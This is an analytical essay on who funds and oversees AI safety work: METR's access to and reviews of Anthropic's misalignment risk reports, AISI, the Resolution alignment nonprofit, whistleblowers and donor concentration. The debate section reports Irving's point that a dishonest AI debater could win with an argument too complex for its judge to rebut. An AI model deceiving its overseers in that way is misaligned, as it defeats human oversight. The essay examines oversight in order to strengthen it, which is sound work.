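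Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions. But even though they had refused a fee, they still cared how the company would react, because METR needs companies to invite it back.

OpenAI had planned for the team to spend two days on its premises, but it later invited them back twice and supplied far more data after they complained of gaps. According to The Decoder, METR says that investigators conducting a full inquiry should be able to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents. In this case the team talked to nine researchers but could not run the main model or study how its behavior had arisen in training. A law, unlike a grant, could require a company to allow all of this.

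### METR and Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much the terms of access matter. In October 2026, METR published a short review of the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in July was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

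*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic made no redactions, and its comments led only to small changes. The reviewers relied entirely on the company's internal report, so they could judge its reasoning but could not look for evidence that Anthropic had missed.

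New terms took effect that month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would have access much like an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that six METR staff had moved into the company's offices and that Anthropic had given up its veto over what they publish. Anthropic kept the right to redact sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

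The first results under closer access appeared on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where it had relied on redacted evidence.

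So the public learned what better-informed people thought but could check less of their reasoning. That is probably a good trade if readers trust METR, and it makes METR's independence more important.

The blogger SE Gyges doubts METR's independence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replies that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the people it reviews, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees.

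Donors could help by paying for more evaluators and a separate office, but the authority to compel cooperation has to come from the law. A bank that refuses to show its books to a supervisor can lose its license, while a developer that stops cooperating with METR loses only some of its reputation.

The comparison with banks also weakens the claim that governments cannot scrutinize companies they court. The American and British governments both want their banks to prosper, and both supervise them. In the United States, fees from national banks fund one of the main supervisors, so its work does not need taxpayers' money. AI therefore lacks an equivalent partly because governments have not yet got around to creating one. The gap may persist if governments are too eager for AI investment, but donors should not assume that it will.

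Companies are already paying for private inspectors. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in an arrangement for Accenture to evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, more than twice AISI's budget. Accenture is also a major Anthropic customer. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator, but that neither exists yet.

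Donors cannot match that spending, and they would waste money trying if companies will pay for routine tests anyway. A small evaluator that takes no fees can instead check a sample of the paid work and publish any differences in the results. It can also speak to lawmakers without representing a client. In September, Painter told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed factual information about what AI systems had done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

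Donations can also tie an evaluator to AI companies. Another nonprofit evaluator, Transluce, got 32 percent of its 2025 revenue from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Transluce gives funders no editorial control, and it publishes these shares so readers can judge its independence for themselves.

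### Reporters

A government that pays for reporting on its own AI programs has a conflict of interest. Private donors have begun to pay for more of this reporting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that trains and funds reporters, has pledged to spend $10 million on newsrooms and independent coverage by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). At $150,000 a year per reporter, that would pay for about 50 reporters for 15 months.

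Tarbell's existing grants are much smaller, from $1,000 to $20,000 for a reporting project. They fund reporting on AI companies, but also on the use of AI by governments and militaries, according to *DEADLINE*, a notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Strengthening journalism is also one aim of the first grants from the foundations behind Humanity AI, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

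Reporting can change what a company does without any new law. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it by threatening to take back shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice within days.

The main weakness of privately funded AI journalism is that the largest funders of AI safety also pay for press coverage of AI. Civic Tech Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the center's supporters. Tarbell refuses anonymous gifts of more than $10,000, which lets readers see this conflict of interest but does not remove it.

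There is some evidence that the funders don't control the coverage. Tarbell publishes Transformer, which criticized pro-safety political groups for hiding their donors and called Anthropic's draft bill weak. Investigating Coefficient's own grants would be a harder test of Transformer's independence. Donors who don't work on AI safety could help by funding AI reporters at general newspapers, whose editors have no ties to the field.

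### Whistleblowers

Governments already pay some whistleblowers well. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. But that program covers violations of securities law, and an AI company can do something alarming without breaking any law. California's SB 53 now protects some AI employees who report serious dangers, and the European Commission accepts confidential tips about violations of the AI Act. Better laws could therefore close much of the remaining gap.

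Until then, donors can pay for lawyers and advice. The nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative lets employees ask outside experts questions without revealing confidential details. This is useful because many people who worry about something at work don't know whether it is dangerous or illegal, and some will learn that it is neither.

People inside government need private help more. An AISI researcher who believed that ministers were suppressing a result could raise it internally or perhaps with a member of Parliament. Publishing a secret result could be a crime, and Britain's Official Secrets Act has no public-interest defense. The government is unlikely to fund good lawyers for people who want to challenge that law. Donors can fund them, as long as the money pays for legal advice and the donors never encourage a leak.

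### Whether AI systems have moral status

A being has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake, as a dog's do. Some philosophers and scientists think future AI systems, or perhaps present ones, could have experiences or interests that deserve consideration. No government department is responsible for investigating this, and the question falls outside AISI's work, which is about what AI might do to people.

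Private money has therefore paid for much of the specialized work. Eleos AI Research, a small nonprofit, studies the question full-time, and Longview Philanthropy runs the Digital Minds Fund to support this work. Companies also pay for some research, but they are badly placed to judge because they have a commercial stake in the answer. A finding that their models could suffer might lead to restrictions on what they sell, while a hint that the models are almost alive could be good publicity.

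The subject is not too odd for governments to fund. In 2021 the British environment department commissioned a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch to review the evidence that crabs, octopuses and similar animals can feel. The team found strong evidence for several groups, and the following year Parliament covered the animals in a new animal welfare law. The European Union's research council was already funding Birch's work on animal sentience.

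Ministers needed to know whether crabs are sentient because they were writing an animal welfare bill. If a legislature ever considers how people may treat AI systems, some department will probably become responsible for the subject and commission its own review. Government would then have a reason to fund this research, but would have a lot of it to catch up on. Until then, donors can pay to develop methods and train a few experts, which a department would need at short notice. They should avoid long commitments to work that a research council would be willing to fund.

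### What arm's-length public bodies can replace

The state can reduce its conflicts of interest by giving up some control over the people it pays. Britain's National Audit Office examines government spending and regularly embarrasses ministers. The BBC reports critically on governments that set its license fee. How free such bodies are depends on who controls their money, their choice of subjects and what they publish:

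| Body | Who sets its budget | Who picks the subjects | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Audit Office | A commission of Parliament | Its head | No minister |
| BBC | Ministers set the license fee | Its editors | In practice, only the BBC |
| British research councils | Ministers set the total | Mostly expert reviewers | In practice, only the researchers |
| AISI | Ministers | The institute, within a remit ministers set | Ministers |
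| METR, when reviewing Anthropic | Donors | METR, within the access Anthropic grants | Nobody, but Anthropic can redact |

AISI has the least formal independence of the five because it is part of a government department. It could be frank in August, and in its November letter to the prime minister, only because officials and ministers chose to be open.

The National Audit Office could replace much private scrutiny of how AISI and ARIA spend their money, and would probably do the job better because it has a legal right to see the government's documents. It could examine, for example, whether AISI will spend its extra £120 million well. But the law forbids it to question the merits of a policy's objectives, so donors can pay think tanks to ask questions such as whether Britain should license AI models rather than test them.

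Public broadcasters reach far more people than donor-funded reporters do, but politicians can cut their income. In 2025 Congress took back $1.1 billion it had already approved for American public broadcasting, and the corporation that distributed the money has since closed. Foundations pledged tens of millions of dollars, a small part of the loss, to keep the most vulnerable local stations running.

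Research councils can and often do fund work on strange subjects, including moral status. British law protects the principle that researchers are best placed to choose among individual projects. But legislators can rule out funding for a whole field. In 2013 Congress barred the US National Science Foundation from funding political science unless a project served national security or the economy. The ban lasted less than a year, but the agency canceled a round of grants because of it. Research on how leaders might abuse AI would be an easy target for a similar ban.

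Donors have the strongest case for funding work that would anger the people who set a public body's budget, and a weaker one for work that is merely unusual. Donors may also be able to make public bodies more independent. If Parliament set AISI's budget and ministers could not block its reports, readers would have more reason to believe the institute when it said a model was safe. A campaign for those changes might cost a few million pounds, far less than building a private rival with AISI's staff and computing power. The drawback is that AISI gets some of its influence from being inside government, where it can brief ministers and work closely with the security services.

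## Private money in research that governments also fund

Governments can legally fund technical research on keeping AI under control, and doing so is not politically embarrassing. Britain, the United States and several other countries already fund it. As public money arrives, private donors have to decide whether to keep funding this research or move their money to work that governments don't fund.

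A problem can be far from solved even when governments fund work on it. In November 2026 AISI told the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But a field that needs much more work can still be a poor use of a particular donor's money.

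### Duplicating a state grant or completing it

Two grants are substitutes if making one lowers the value of the other, and complements if making one raises it.

Suppose the government gives a laboratory $1 million for ten experiments on whether AI models can supervise each other. A donor could spend another $1 million on having a second laboratory repeat all ten, which would be a useful check, worth perhaps two new experiments. But if the government grant covers salaries and only enough computing time for three of the ten experiments, a donor could instead pay for the computing time the laboratory needs to finish the other seven.

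If $1 million would buy five equally useful experiments in a field with no state funding, the donor should leave the field in the first version and stay in the second. The state's total budget for the field doesn't determine the answer in either case. Complementary funding also has a limit, because a second $1 million of computing time adds nothing once the laboratory has finished all ten experiments.

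A donor can also weaken the state's research, which is worse than duplicating it. If the donor uses the $1 million to hire away the state laboratory's lead researcher, the new team might finish eight experiments while the laboratory drops from ten to four. The field would then have gained only two experiments, although the donor would report eight.

### Resolution

All three possibilities arise with Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. It works on alignment, or making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In July Coefficient Giving awarded it $160 million, which Coefficient's chief executive called "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The grant is about 1.8 times AISI's annual budget. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists $108 million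 as a base, with the other $52 million depending on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs.

Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, left Google DeepMind in December 2023 and joined the AI Security Institute (AISI) the following April as a research director. He later became its chief scientist, a post he held until 2026, and wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he would stay on as an adviser. Two of his cofounders, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, also came from AISI. Most of the others came from Timaeus, a small nonprofit that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to alignment.

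Resolution is looking for reasons to believe, before anyone trains a superintelligent system, that it will behave well. AI companies mostly test the models they have and fix what goes wrong. Irving objects that good behavior in today's models may not carry over to much more capable ones. He told 80,000 Hours about an early DeepMind chatbot that his team had trained to avoid racist answers to factual questions. When they trained it to write poetry as well, it readily wrote racist poems.

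Among other things, Resolution aims to produce asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that, under stated assumptions, a training method will reduce the chance of unsafe behavior to a tolerable level given enough training and data. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, the systems behind modern AI. Resolution does not expect to prove one for neural networks, but it hopes to prove guarantees for idealized training and then move real training closer to the ideal.

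An older experiment shows why theory might help. One proposal for supervising very capable models is to have two of them debate while a less capable judge picks the winner. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, tested this at OpenAI with people instead of models debating physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. Irving says a dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it, so the judge heard a plausible case and no rebuttal. He says researchers still have no good solution, and mathematicians can study the problem on paper before any model is capable enough to exploit it.

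Resolution lists five areas it may work on: supervising models that are stronger than their supervisors, how neural networks learn, estimating rare failures, game theory, and the "personas" that models adopt. It says none is likely to succeed alone. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of success, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one succeeded. The chances are probably not independent, because all five could fail if superintelligence arrives too soon. Resolution also plans to have AI systems do much of the research, and admits that their mistakes may be hard to catch.

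In a public debate in August, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, said that aligning superintelligence was beyond current human institutions (gustaf 2026, *Transcript*). Irving strongly disagreed. If Yudkowsky is right, the $160 million would do more good funding advocacy to slow AI development, unless Resolution's failures persuade others that the problem is hard. Resolution counts finding obstacles to alignment as one of its goals.

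### Why he left, and what AISI lost

Irving said he left AISI for family reasons and was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area. He called AISI his favorite job to date, said that friction with the rest of government had in many ways fallen, and urged experienced researchers to apply for his old post.

Both of Resolution's reasons for being independent are reasons not to join an AI company. It may need to raise the alarm if it finds only obstacles, which is easier from outside a company, and it thinks the companies' safety research has narrowed to too few approaches. The first reason could also apply to joining a government institute, though AISI's November letter shows that officials can raise the alarm too.

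Irving wrote that AISI's work is sometimes good because AISI is part of the government, and sometimes because it is an independent research organization full of talented people. Work that is good for the second reason loses little by moving with him to a nonprofit, but work that relies on being in government is hard to do anywhere else. One example is advising on the wording of the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024.

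By the end, Irving spent roughly 20 percent of his time on alignment and 80 percent on broader advice to AISI's research teams. If he now spends even half his time on alignment, the field gets two and a half times as much alignment work from him as before. AISI has lost most of a senior adviser's time, and his continuing role only partly makes up for that.

The clearest sign of damage is that the second round of AISI's Alignment Project, promised for the summer, has not opened. AISI has given no reason. The loss of Holness-Tofts, who had led the project's strategy and operations according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*, is a plausible one. But AISI was also changing its leadership, and a new director might have paused the fund anyway. In August Henry de Zoete replaced an interim director who was returning to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new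 executives to top team* (2026) reported.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is still working on alignment. In October it was advertising for a team leader in its alignment group and for researchers to attack other people's alignment methods, and it was inviting interest from possible research directors. The three founders are a small part of a technical staff of more than 100, but more of the much smaller alignment team followed them.

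Pay makes it harder for the AI Security Institute (AISI) to replace staff who leave. Its job advertisement *Workstream Lead* offers £125,000 to £135,000 a year (about $170,000 to $180,000). Resolution says its pay is well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, although it cannot match shares in a leading AI company. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with attracting top technical talent to government despite paying less than the private sector. AISI now also has to compete for that talent with Resolution, a charity.

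It is not clear that the grant caused the departures, because Resolution launched before it announced the money, when it was still hoping to raise $100 million to $150 million. But its founders may have had good reason to expect a large gift, and the grant will help it hire more people from the same small pool. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, mostly experienced researchers, and concedes that it may worsen the shortage of people able to found other groups. It does not plan to train beginners, so it will not add new researchers to the pool.

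The grant probably did something AISI could not have done. Matching it would have taken AISI's entire budget for almost two years, and Irving was leaving London anyway. The loss to AISI looks real but temporary, if it can fill the posts. The next donor to make such a grant could pay to train several junior researchers for each senior one the grantee hires from government.

### One organization or sixty projects

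The Alignment Project and Resolution pay for similar research in very different ways.

| | Alignment Project, first round | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £27 million (about $36 million) | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional |
| Source | 16 public, corporate and private backers | Coefficient Giving |
| Who does the work | 60 projects in 8 countries | One organization, mostly in Berkeley |
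| Size of awards | £50,000 to £1 million | Internal budgets, plus a small fund for outsiders |
| Main strength | Reaches new fields | Researchers share ideas daily |

The average award in the Alignment Project is about £450,000. Its winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep an AI system in check, and physicists at Stanford who are trying to make the results of training more predictable. Few of them would move to Berkeley to work for a new nonprofit, so the state program reached researchers whom Resolution probably could not hire.

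Resolution argues for a single large organization on the grounds of speed. Groups that exchange ideas every six months would do so only a handful of times if superintelligence arrived within a few years. A large organization can also afford the security that AI companies may demand before sharing their best models, and it can buy far more computing power than a professor with £450,000.

The Alignment Project and Resolution overlap in subject. One Alignment Project grant went to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, for "Scientist AI", a design meant to judge claims without pursuing goals of its own. Resolution lists Scientist AI among the approaches it may study, along with mechanism design, the economists' specialty. The work looks more complementary than duplicative, because Resolution could test at scale what academics develop on paper. The two would duplicate each other if both paid for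 the same theorems.

A cheaper way to complement government funding would have been to fund some of the 41 proposals that the Alignment Project shortlisted, helped to improve, and then turned down. At the average award, all 41 would have cost about £18 million ($25 million), less than half of the conditional part of Resolution's grant. Reviewers presumably had good reasons for rejecting some, but AISI had already paid for the vetting, so a donor with access to the reviews could have picked out the best in a few days. Resolution could spend its small budget for funding outsiders on projects like these, especially while AISI has no new funding round.

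### Paying into the same program

Donors can pay into a state program instead of working alongside it. The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and partners who joined by February 2026 added £12 million, according to the AI Security Institute. The UK government's list of 16 backers includes public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, four technology companies, and private funders such as Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, but not Coefficient Giving.

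Nearly half of the £12 million came from OpenAI. The company's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the contribution at $7.5 million and says OpenAI wants to support ideas that researchers can pursue outside the leading laboratories. AISI's reviewers stand between OpenAI and the researchers, some of whom may find faults in OpenAI's methods. A private donor with shares in an AI company could use the same arrangement.

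Co-funding also gives a donor's grantees help that money alone would not buy. Alignment Project winners can get cloud computing credits and regular advice from an AISI researcher, though AISI may find the advice harder to provide now that part of its alignment team has left. In return, the donor gives up most of its say over which projects are funded and has to accept the government's timetable.

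Donors and governments can both overstate how much extra money they bring to a joint program. If a donor gives £1 million on condition that the state adds £1 million, each can claim to have doubled its money. But the program has only £2 million in total, and the state might have spent its half on similar work anyway.

The main American example is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program that the National Science Foundation (NSF) opened in 2023 with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. They planned to spend $20 million on making systems that learn from data behave safely, including in situations their designers had not foreseen. The NSF announced $10.9 million in awards that fall. Open Philanthropy could have funded the same professors directly, but a federal program brought the subject to computer scientists who had never dealt with an AI safety donor and showed their universities that the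 work was respectable. That effect was probably greater in 2023 than it would be now. The program did not become a regular yearly competition, which shows the weakness of co-funding as a way to build something permanent.

### Tools for the state

Some private projects produce tools that governments can use. Founders Pledge has backed a shared schema for AI test results, which is an agreed format for recording which model the testers used, which version of the test they ran, and with what settings. The American testing center has adopted it. Without those details, two laboratories can report different scores on the same test and nobody can tell whether the models differ or only the settings. Related summaries called Eval Cards put information about a model's tests into a common layout that people can read and compare.

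A shared schema for reporting test results is a strong complement to state testing. It costs little compared with the tests, and each result that uses it makes earlier ones easier to interpret. A government could write one, but other countries and rival companies may more readily accept a format that none of them owns.

An agency's adoption of the schema is only a first step, however. As long as the American center keeps its reports on particular models private, it could use the schema for every test without the public seeing any more results. Better measures of success would be how many results are published in the format each year and whether anyone finds an error by comparing them.

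Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AI safety nonprofits in several countries use testing software that AISI, a government body, gives away. A donor who funded a rival to that software would mostly duplicate it. Paying a programmer to fix its faults or add new tests would complement it and cost much less.

### Specialists on loan

Donors also pay for specialists to work inside government. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run fellowships in Congress since 1973. A 1970 law lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits while those employers pay part or all of the salary. In AI, the Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the best-known program, which places specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The institute is a nonprofit that started in 2022 with money from Open Philanthropy.

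Such a fellow complements government funding in the strict sense of raising its value. An agency that has $10 million for testing but nobody who can design a good test will waste some of the money, and one specialist could make the rest more useful.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working on AI policy in important Senate offices and federal departments. Critics saw a conflict of interest because a billionaire's foundation was helping to pay people who advised on laws it cared about, and some of its leaders had personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The critics also feared that the fellows would steer Congress toward remote catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination, or toward licensing rules that would protect the largest companies.

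Defenders reply that the offices interview, select and supervise the fellows, and that the donor does not choose their jobs or tell them what to recommend. House ethics guidance forbids an office to give fellows duties that benefit their sponsor, other than by broadening the fellows' knowledge. Without fellows, a congressional aide with a technical question would often have to ask a company lobbyist. Later in 2023, Politico reported that Microsoft, Google and other technology firms had also helped fund the placement of AI fellows in the Senate.

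The reply deals well with the charge that donors give orders, but less well with the concern about selection. A program that recruits people worried about catastrophic risk, and trains them among others who share that worry, doesn't need to instruct anyone. The ethics rule does little about this, because a foundation that wants stricter AI laws gains no money when Congress passes them. The problem may still be harmful even though the comparison with corporate fellows shows that it is common.

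It would help if programs published every fellow's placement and funding, took money from donors who disagree with one another, and kept fellows away from decisions about their funders' grantees. Congress could also hire its own experts, as it did through its Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995. Donors who believe fellowships only fill a gap should welcome such hiring, since it would make many fellowships unnecessary.

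### Pilots and hand-overs

Donors often hope to test an idea on a small scale and then have the government take it over. A modest grant can have a large effect this way, but only if an agency wants the project, accepts the evidence that it works, and has a budget line to pay for it.

An agency is more likely to want a project that its own officials helped design. Someone at the agency also needs the authority to make a promise. CAISSI has changed leaders so often that a donor planning a two-year pilot there could not know who would be in charge when it ended.

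Evidence that satisfies a foundation may not satisfy a government agency. Officials may distrust an evaluation that the project's donor paid for, or need proof that the project works with ordinary staff and on government computers. The donor and the agency can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on how to measure success before the pilot starts and letting the agency's staff run the final test.

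Budgets cause the most trouble, because officials can think a pilot is good and still have no money for it. The Treasury sets AISI's budget several years ahead, so a pilot that ends in 2027 will probably have to displace something AISI already does, or wait for extra funding like October's. In the United States, even a program that Congress has authorized may get no money.

Andrew Carnegie helped build nearly 1,700 American public libraries, but before he paid, he normally required the town to supply the land and promise to spend a tenth of his gift on upkeep every year. Few AI agencies could commit money for decades, but an agency could include a sum in its next budget request before the pilot begins.

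Suppose a donor's pilot has a 70 percent chance of finding a willing agency, the agency then has a 60 percent chance of accepting the evidence, and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of finding the money. The state would take over 21 percent of such pilots. At $3 million per pilot, the donor spends about $14 million for each one the state takes over. That may still be a bargain if the state goes on to spend $10 million a year on something useful, but the average pilot also has to produce useful knowledge when the state doesn't take it over.

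If the state does not take over a donor's project, the donor may find it hard to stop funding it. By then the project has staff and users, and closing it would waste what they have learned. Officials may notice that the donor will pay rather than let it close. Suppose a team costs $2 million a year, and there is a 40 percent chance at the end of each year that the state takes over. The donor pays for 2.5 years on average, or $5 million. If the chance falls to 10 percent because officials expect the donor to renew every time, the donor pays for ten years on average, or $20 million.

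Coefficient could face a version of this with Resolution, which hopes to raise at least ten times its original target if its first results are good. That would be $1 billion or more, far more than AISI could provide. Resolution plans to look for other funders once it has results. If it doesn't find them, Coefficient will have to choose between paying for most of a very large organization and letting it shrink. Coefficient has limited its commitment so far by making $52 million conditional, but that won't make the choice easier.

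A donor can reduce the danger by setting an end date at the start and keeping to it, asking the agency to pay a growing share each year, and reserving enough money to close the project properly. If the state declines to pay, the donor should reassess the project as if it were a new application. Some pilots deserve permanent private funding, but the money already spent on them is not a reason to provide it.

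## Limits on the freedom of private donors

If Coefficient Giving stopped funding Resolution, few other donors could replace a $160 million grant. Most private money for AI safety comes from a handful of people. Much of their wealth depends on AI companies, and they are not accountable to voters.

### How concentrated the money is

If the 2026 forecasts hold, Coefficient will give $1 billion of the $1.75 billion from the six largest funders, or 57 percent, down from 75 percent in 2025. The 2026 share is uncertain because it depends on several forecasts. If Coefficient gave the same amount as in 2025 and the others met their forecasts, its share would be 35 percent.

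Economists often summarize concentration by squaring each funder's share, adding up the squares and dividing 1 by the sum. The result is the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. For the six funders, it was 1.7 in 2025 and will be about 2.6 in 2026, so funding is becoming less concentrated, though it was extremely concentrated to begin with.

Coefficient's influence also extends beyond its own grants. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff write that they advise dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give. Many grantees depend heavily on Coefficient. Ben Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours wrote in early 2025 that many organizations got roughly 80 percent of their budgets from Good Ventures. An adviser to large donors recalls charities asking in strategy meetings what Coefficient would think of an idea.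 He would prefer two funders of Coefficient's present size to one twice as big, though he runs a fund that would benefit if donors spread their money more widely.

The argument for having several funders assumes that they make different mistakes. Suppose 100 useful and 100 harmful proposals need money, and an ordinary funder backs 60 of the useful ones and 10 of the harmful ones. If three such funders judge independently, a proposal gets money when any one of them backs it.

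| | Useful projects funded | Harmful projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary funder | 60 | 10 |
| Three ordinary funders | 94 | 27 |
| One funder with better specialists | 80 | 5 |

Three funders support 34 useful projects that a single funder would have missed, but also 17 additional harmful ones. Ignoring the projects' cost, this is a net benefit unless a harmful project does about twice as much damage as a useful one does good.

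Defenders of large funders reply that larger funders can build more expertise, as in the bottom row. There, the specialist funder does better than three ordinary ones if the harm from a harmful project is more than about 60 percent as large as the benefit from a useful one. Coefficient has about 70 people working on AI safety, while the OpenAI Foundation has two. Coefficient also tripled its technical safety team in about a year, and its grants in that area grew nearly as fast. By its own assessment, those grants did about as much good per dollar as before. If so, it had been missing good projects for lack of staff, and it would find more of them if it grew.

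Three funders who always agreed would find the same useful projects as one. AI safety funders hire from a small community and often compare notes. The OpenAI Foundation, for instance, recruited the head of its disease work from Coefficient. A new funder that hires Coefficient's former staff will probably add less variety than a more independent funder would.

### Where the donors' wealth comes from

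The largest funders also share sources of wealth. Jaan Tallinn, who made his first fortune at Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic Ventures, also invested. Four of the six largest funders of AI safety are early Anthropic investors or are funded by one. A fifth, the OpenAI Foundation, owns a large part of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. These five account for 80 percent of the money expected in 2026.

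If AI shares lost their value, 80 percent of the money would not necessarily disappear, because the investors had other wealth and some may have sold their shares. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to AI, but he gives no figures.

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, now Meta, which spends heavily on AI. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that in 2025 he and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, which their spokesperson did not name, so that they would not profit personally. The move addresses the suspicion that they fund AI safety to enrich themselves, but it does not protect their giving from a fall in Anthropic's shares.

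The OpenAI Foundation is the most exposed, since its wealth is mostly OpenAI stock. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) valued its 26 percent stake at about $220 billion in May. In September, OpenAI wanted a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI has since sought $1.25 trillion, which would make the stake worth $325 billion, $39 billion less than at $1.4 trillion.

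Anthropic's money could reach charity in three ways, which Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, separates:

- About half of the company's employees have joined a program for donating shares. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each that a newer employee pledges.
- The seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the price Anthropic set for its listing. Anthropic's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.
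- The company put 5 percent of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

Anthropic wholly owns the Public Benefit Fund, so the fund's grants will be closer to industry spending than to private donations. A safety group that needs independence from Anthropic gains little by replacing the company's money with the fund's.

### The $40 billion projection

In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's Alexander Berger said he expects giving to increase, by about $40 billion a year if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends.

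Berger's figure uses an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at Stripe, that the two listings would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. It assumes that donors spend 10 percent of those assets a year. Private foundations only have to pay out about 5 percent, and donor-advised funds have no annual minimum. At 5 percent, donors would spend less than $20 billion a year. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* accepts 10 percent as a reasonable assumption but warns that the range of outcomes is much wider than a single number suggests.

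The $40 billion would also cover every cause, including global health and animal welfare. If a tenth of it went to AI safety, which nobody has promised, that would be $4 billion a year, more than double what the six largest funders may give in 2026.

Half of Berger's condition is still unmet, because OpenAI has not gone public. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in September that the company would not rush to do so (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). By December 1, OpenAI had postponed its listing to the first half of 2027. The OpenAI Foundation has already given money and can give more before then, but a listing would make its shares much easier to sell.

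### After Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. Anthropic (2026) reported selling 1.127 billion shares at $83, which comes to about $93.5 billion. The sale raised money for the company, not for its donors, most of whom could not yet sell their shares.

TechCrunch estimated that the Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledges and the matching shares were together worth $156 billion at about $95 a share. The total, which leaves out the founders' pledges, has moved a lot since:

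| 2026 | Share price | Value of the same shares |
|---|---|---|
| Listing price, set November 18 | $83 | $136 billion |
| Early trading, November 19 | About $95 | $156 billion |
| Close on November 23 | $87.64 | $144 billion |
| December 4 | About $120 | About $198 billion |

The last row uses Fortune's report that the shares were about 45 percent above the listing price. The charitable total rose by around $54 billion in 11 days, and it could fall as quickly. That increase is about 30 times what the six AI safety funders may give this year.

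Little of this wealth can reach charities yet. Most holders have to wait up to 180 days to sell, until about May 17, 2027, though they could sell sooner depending on when the company reports its first-quarter results. The founders may have to wait up to a year to sell most of their shares. Canelakes also lists gifts the company has already promised: $50 million for San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits, $150 million for a fellowship that helps charities use AI, and $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs. These may be good causes, but none of them is AI safety in the sense of preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

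### If AI shares crash

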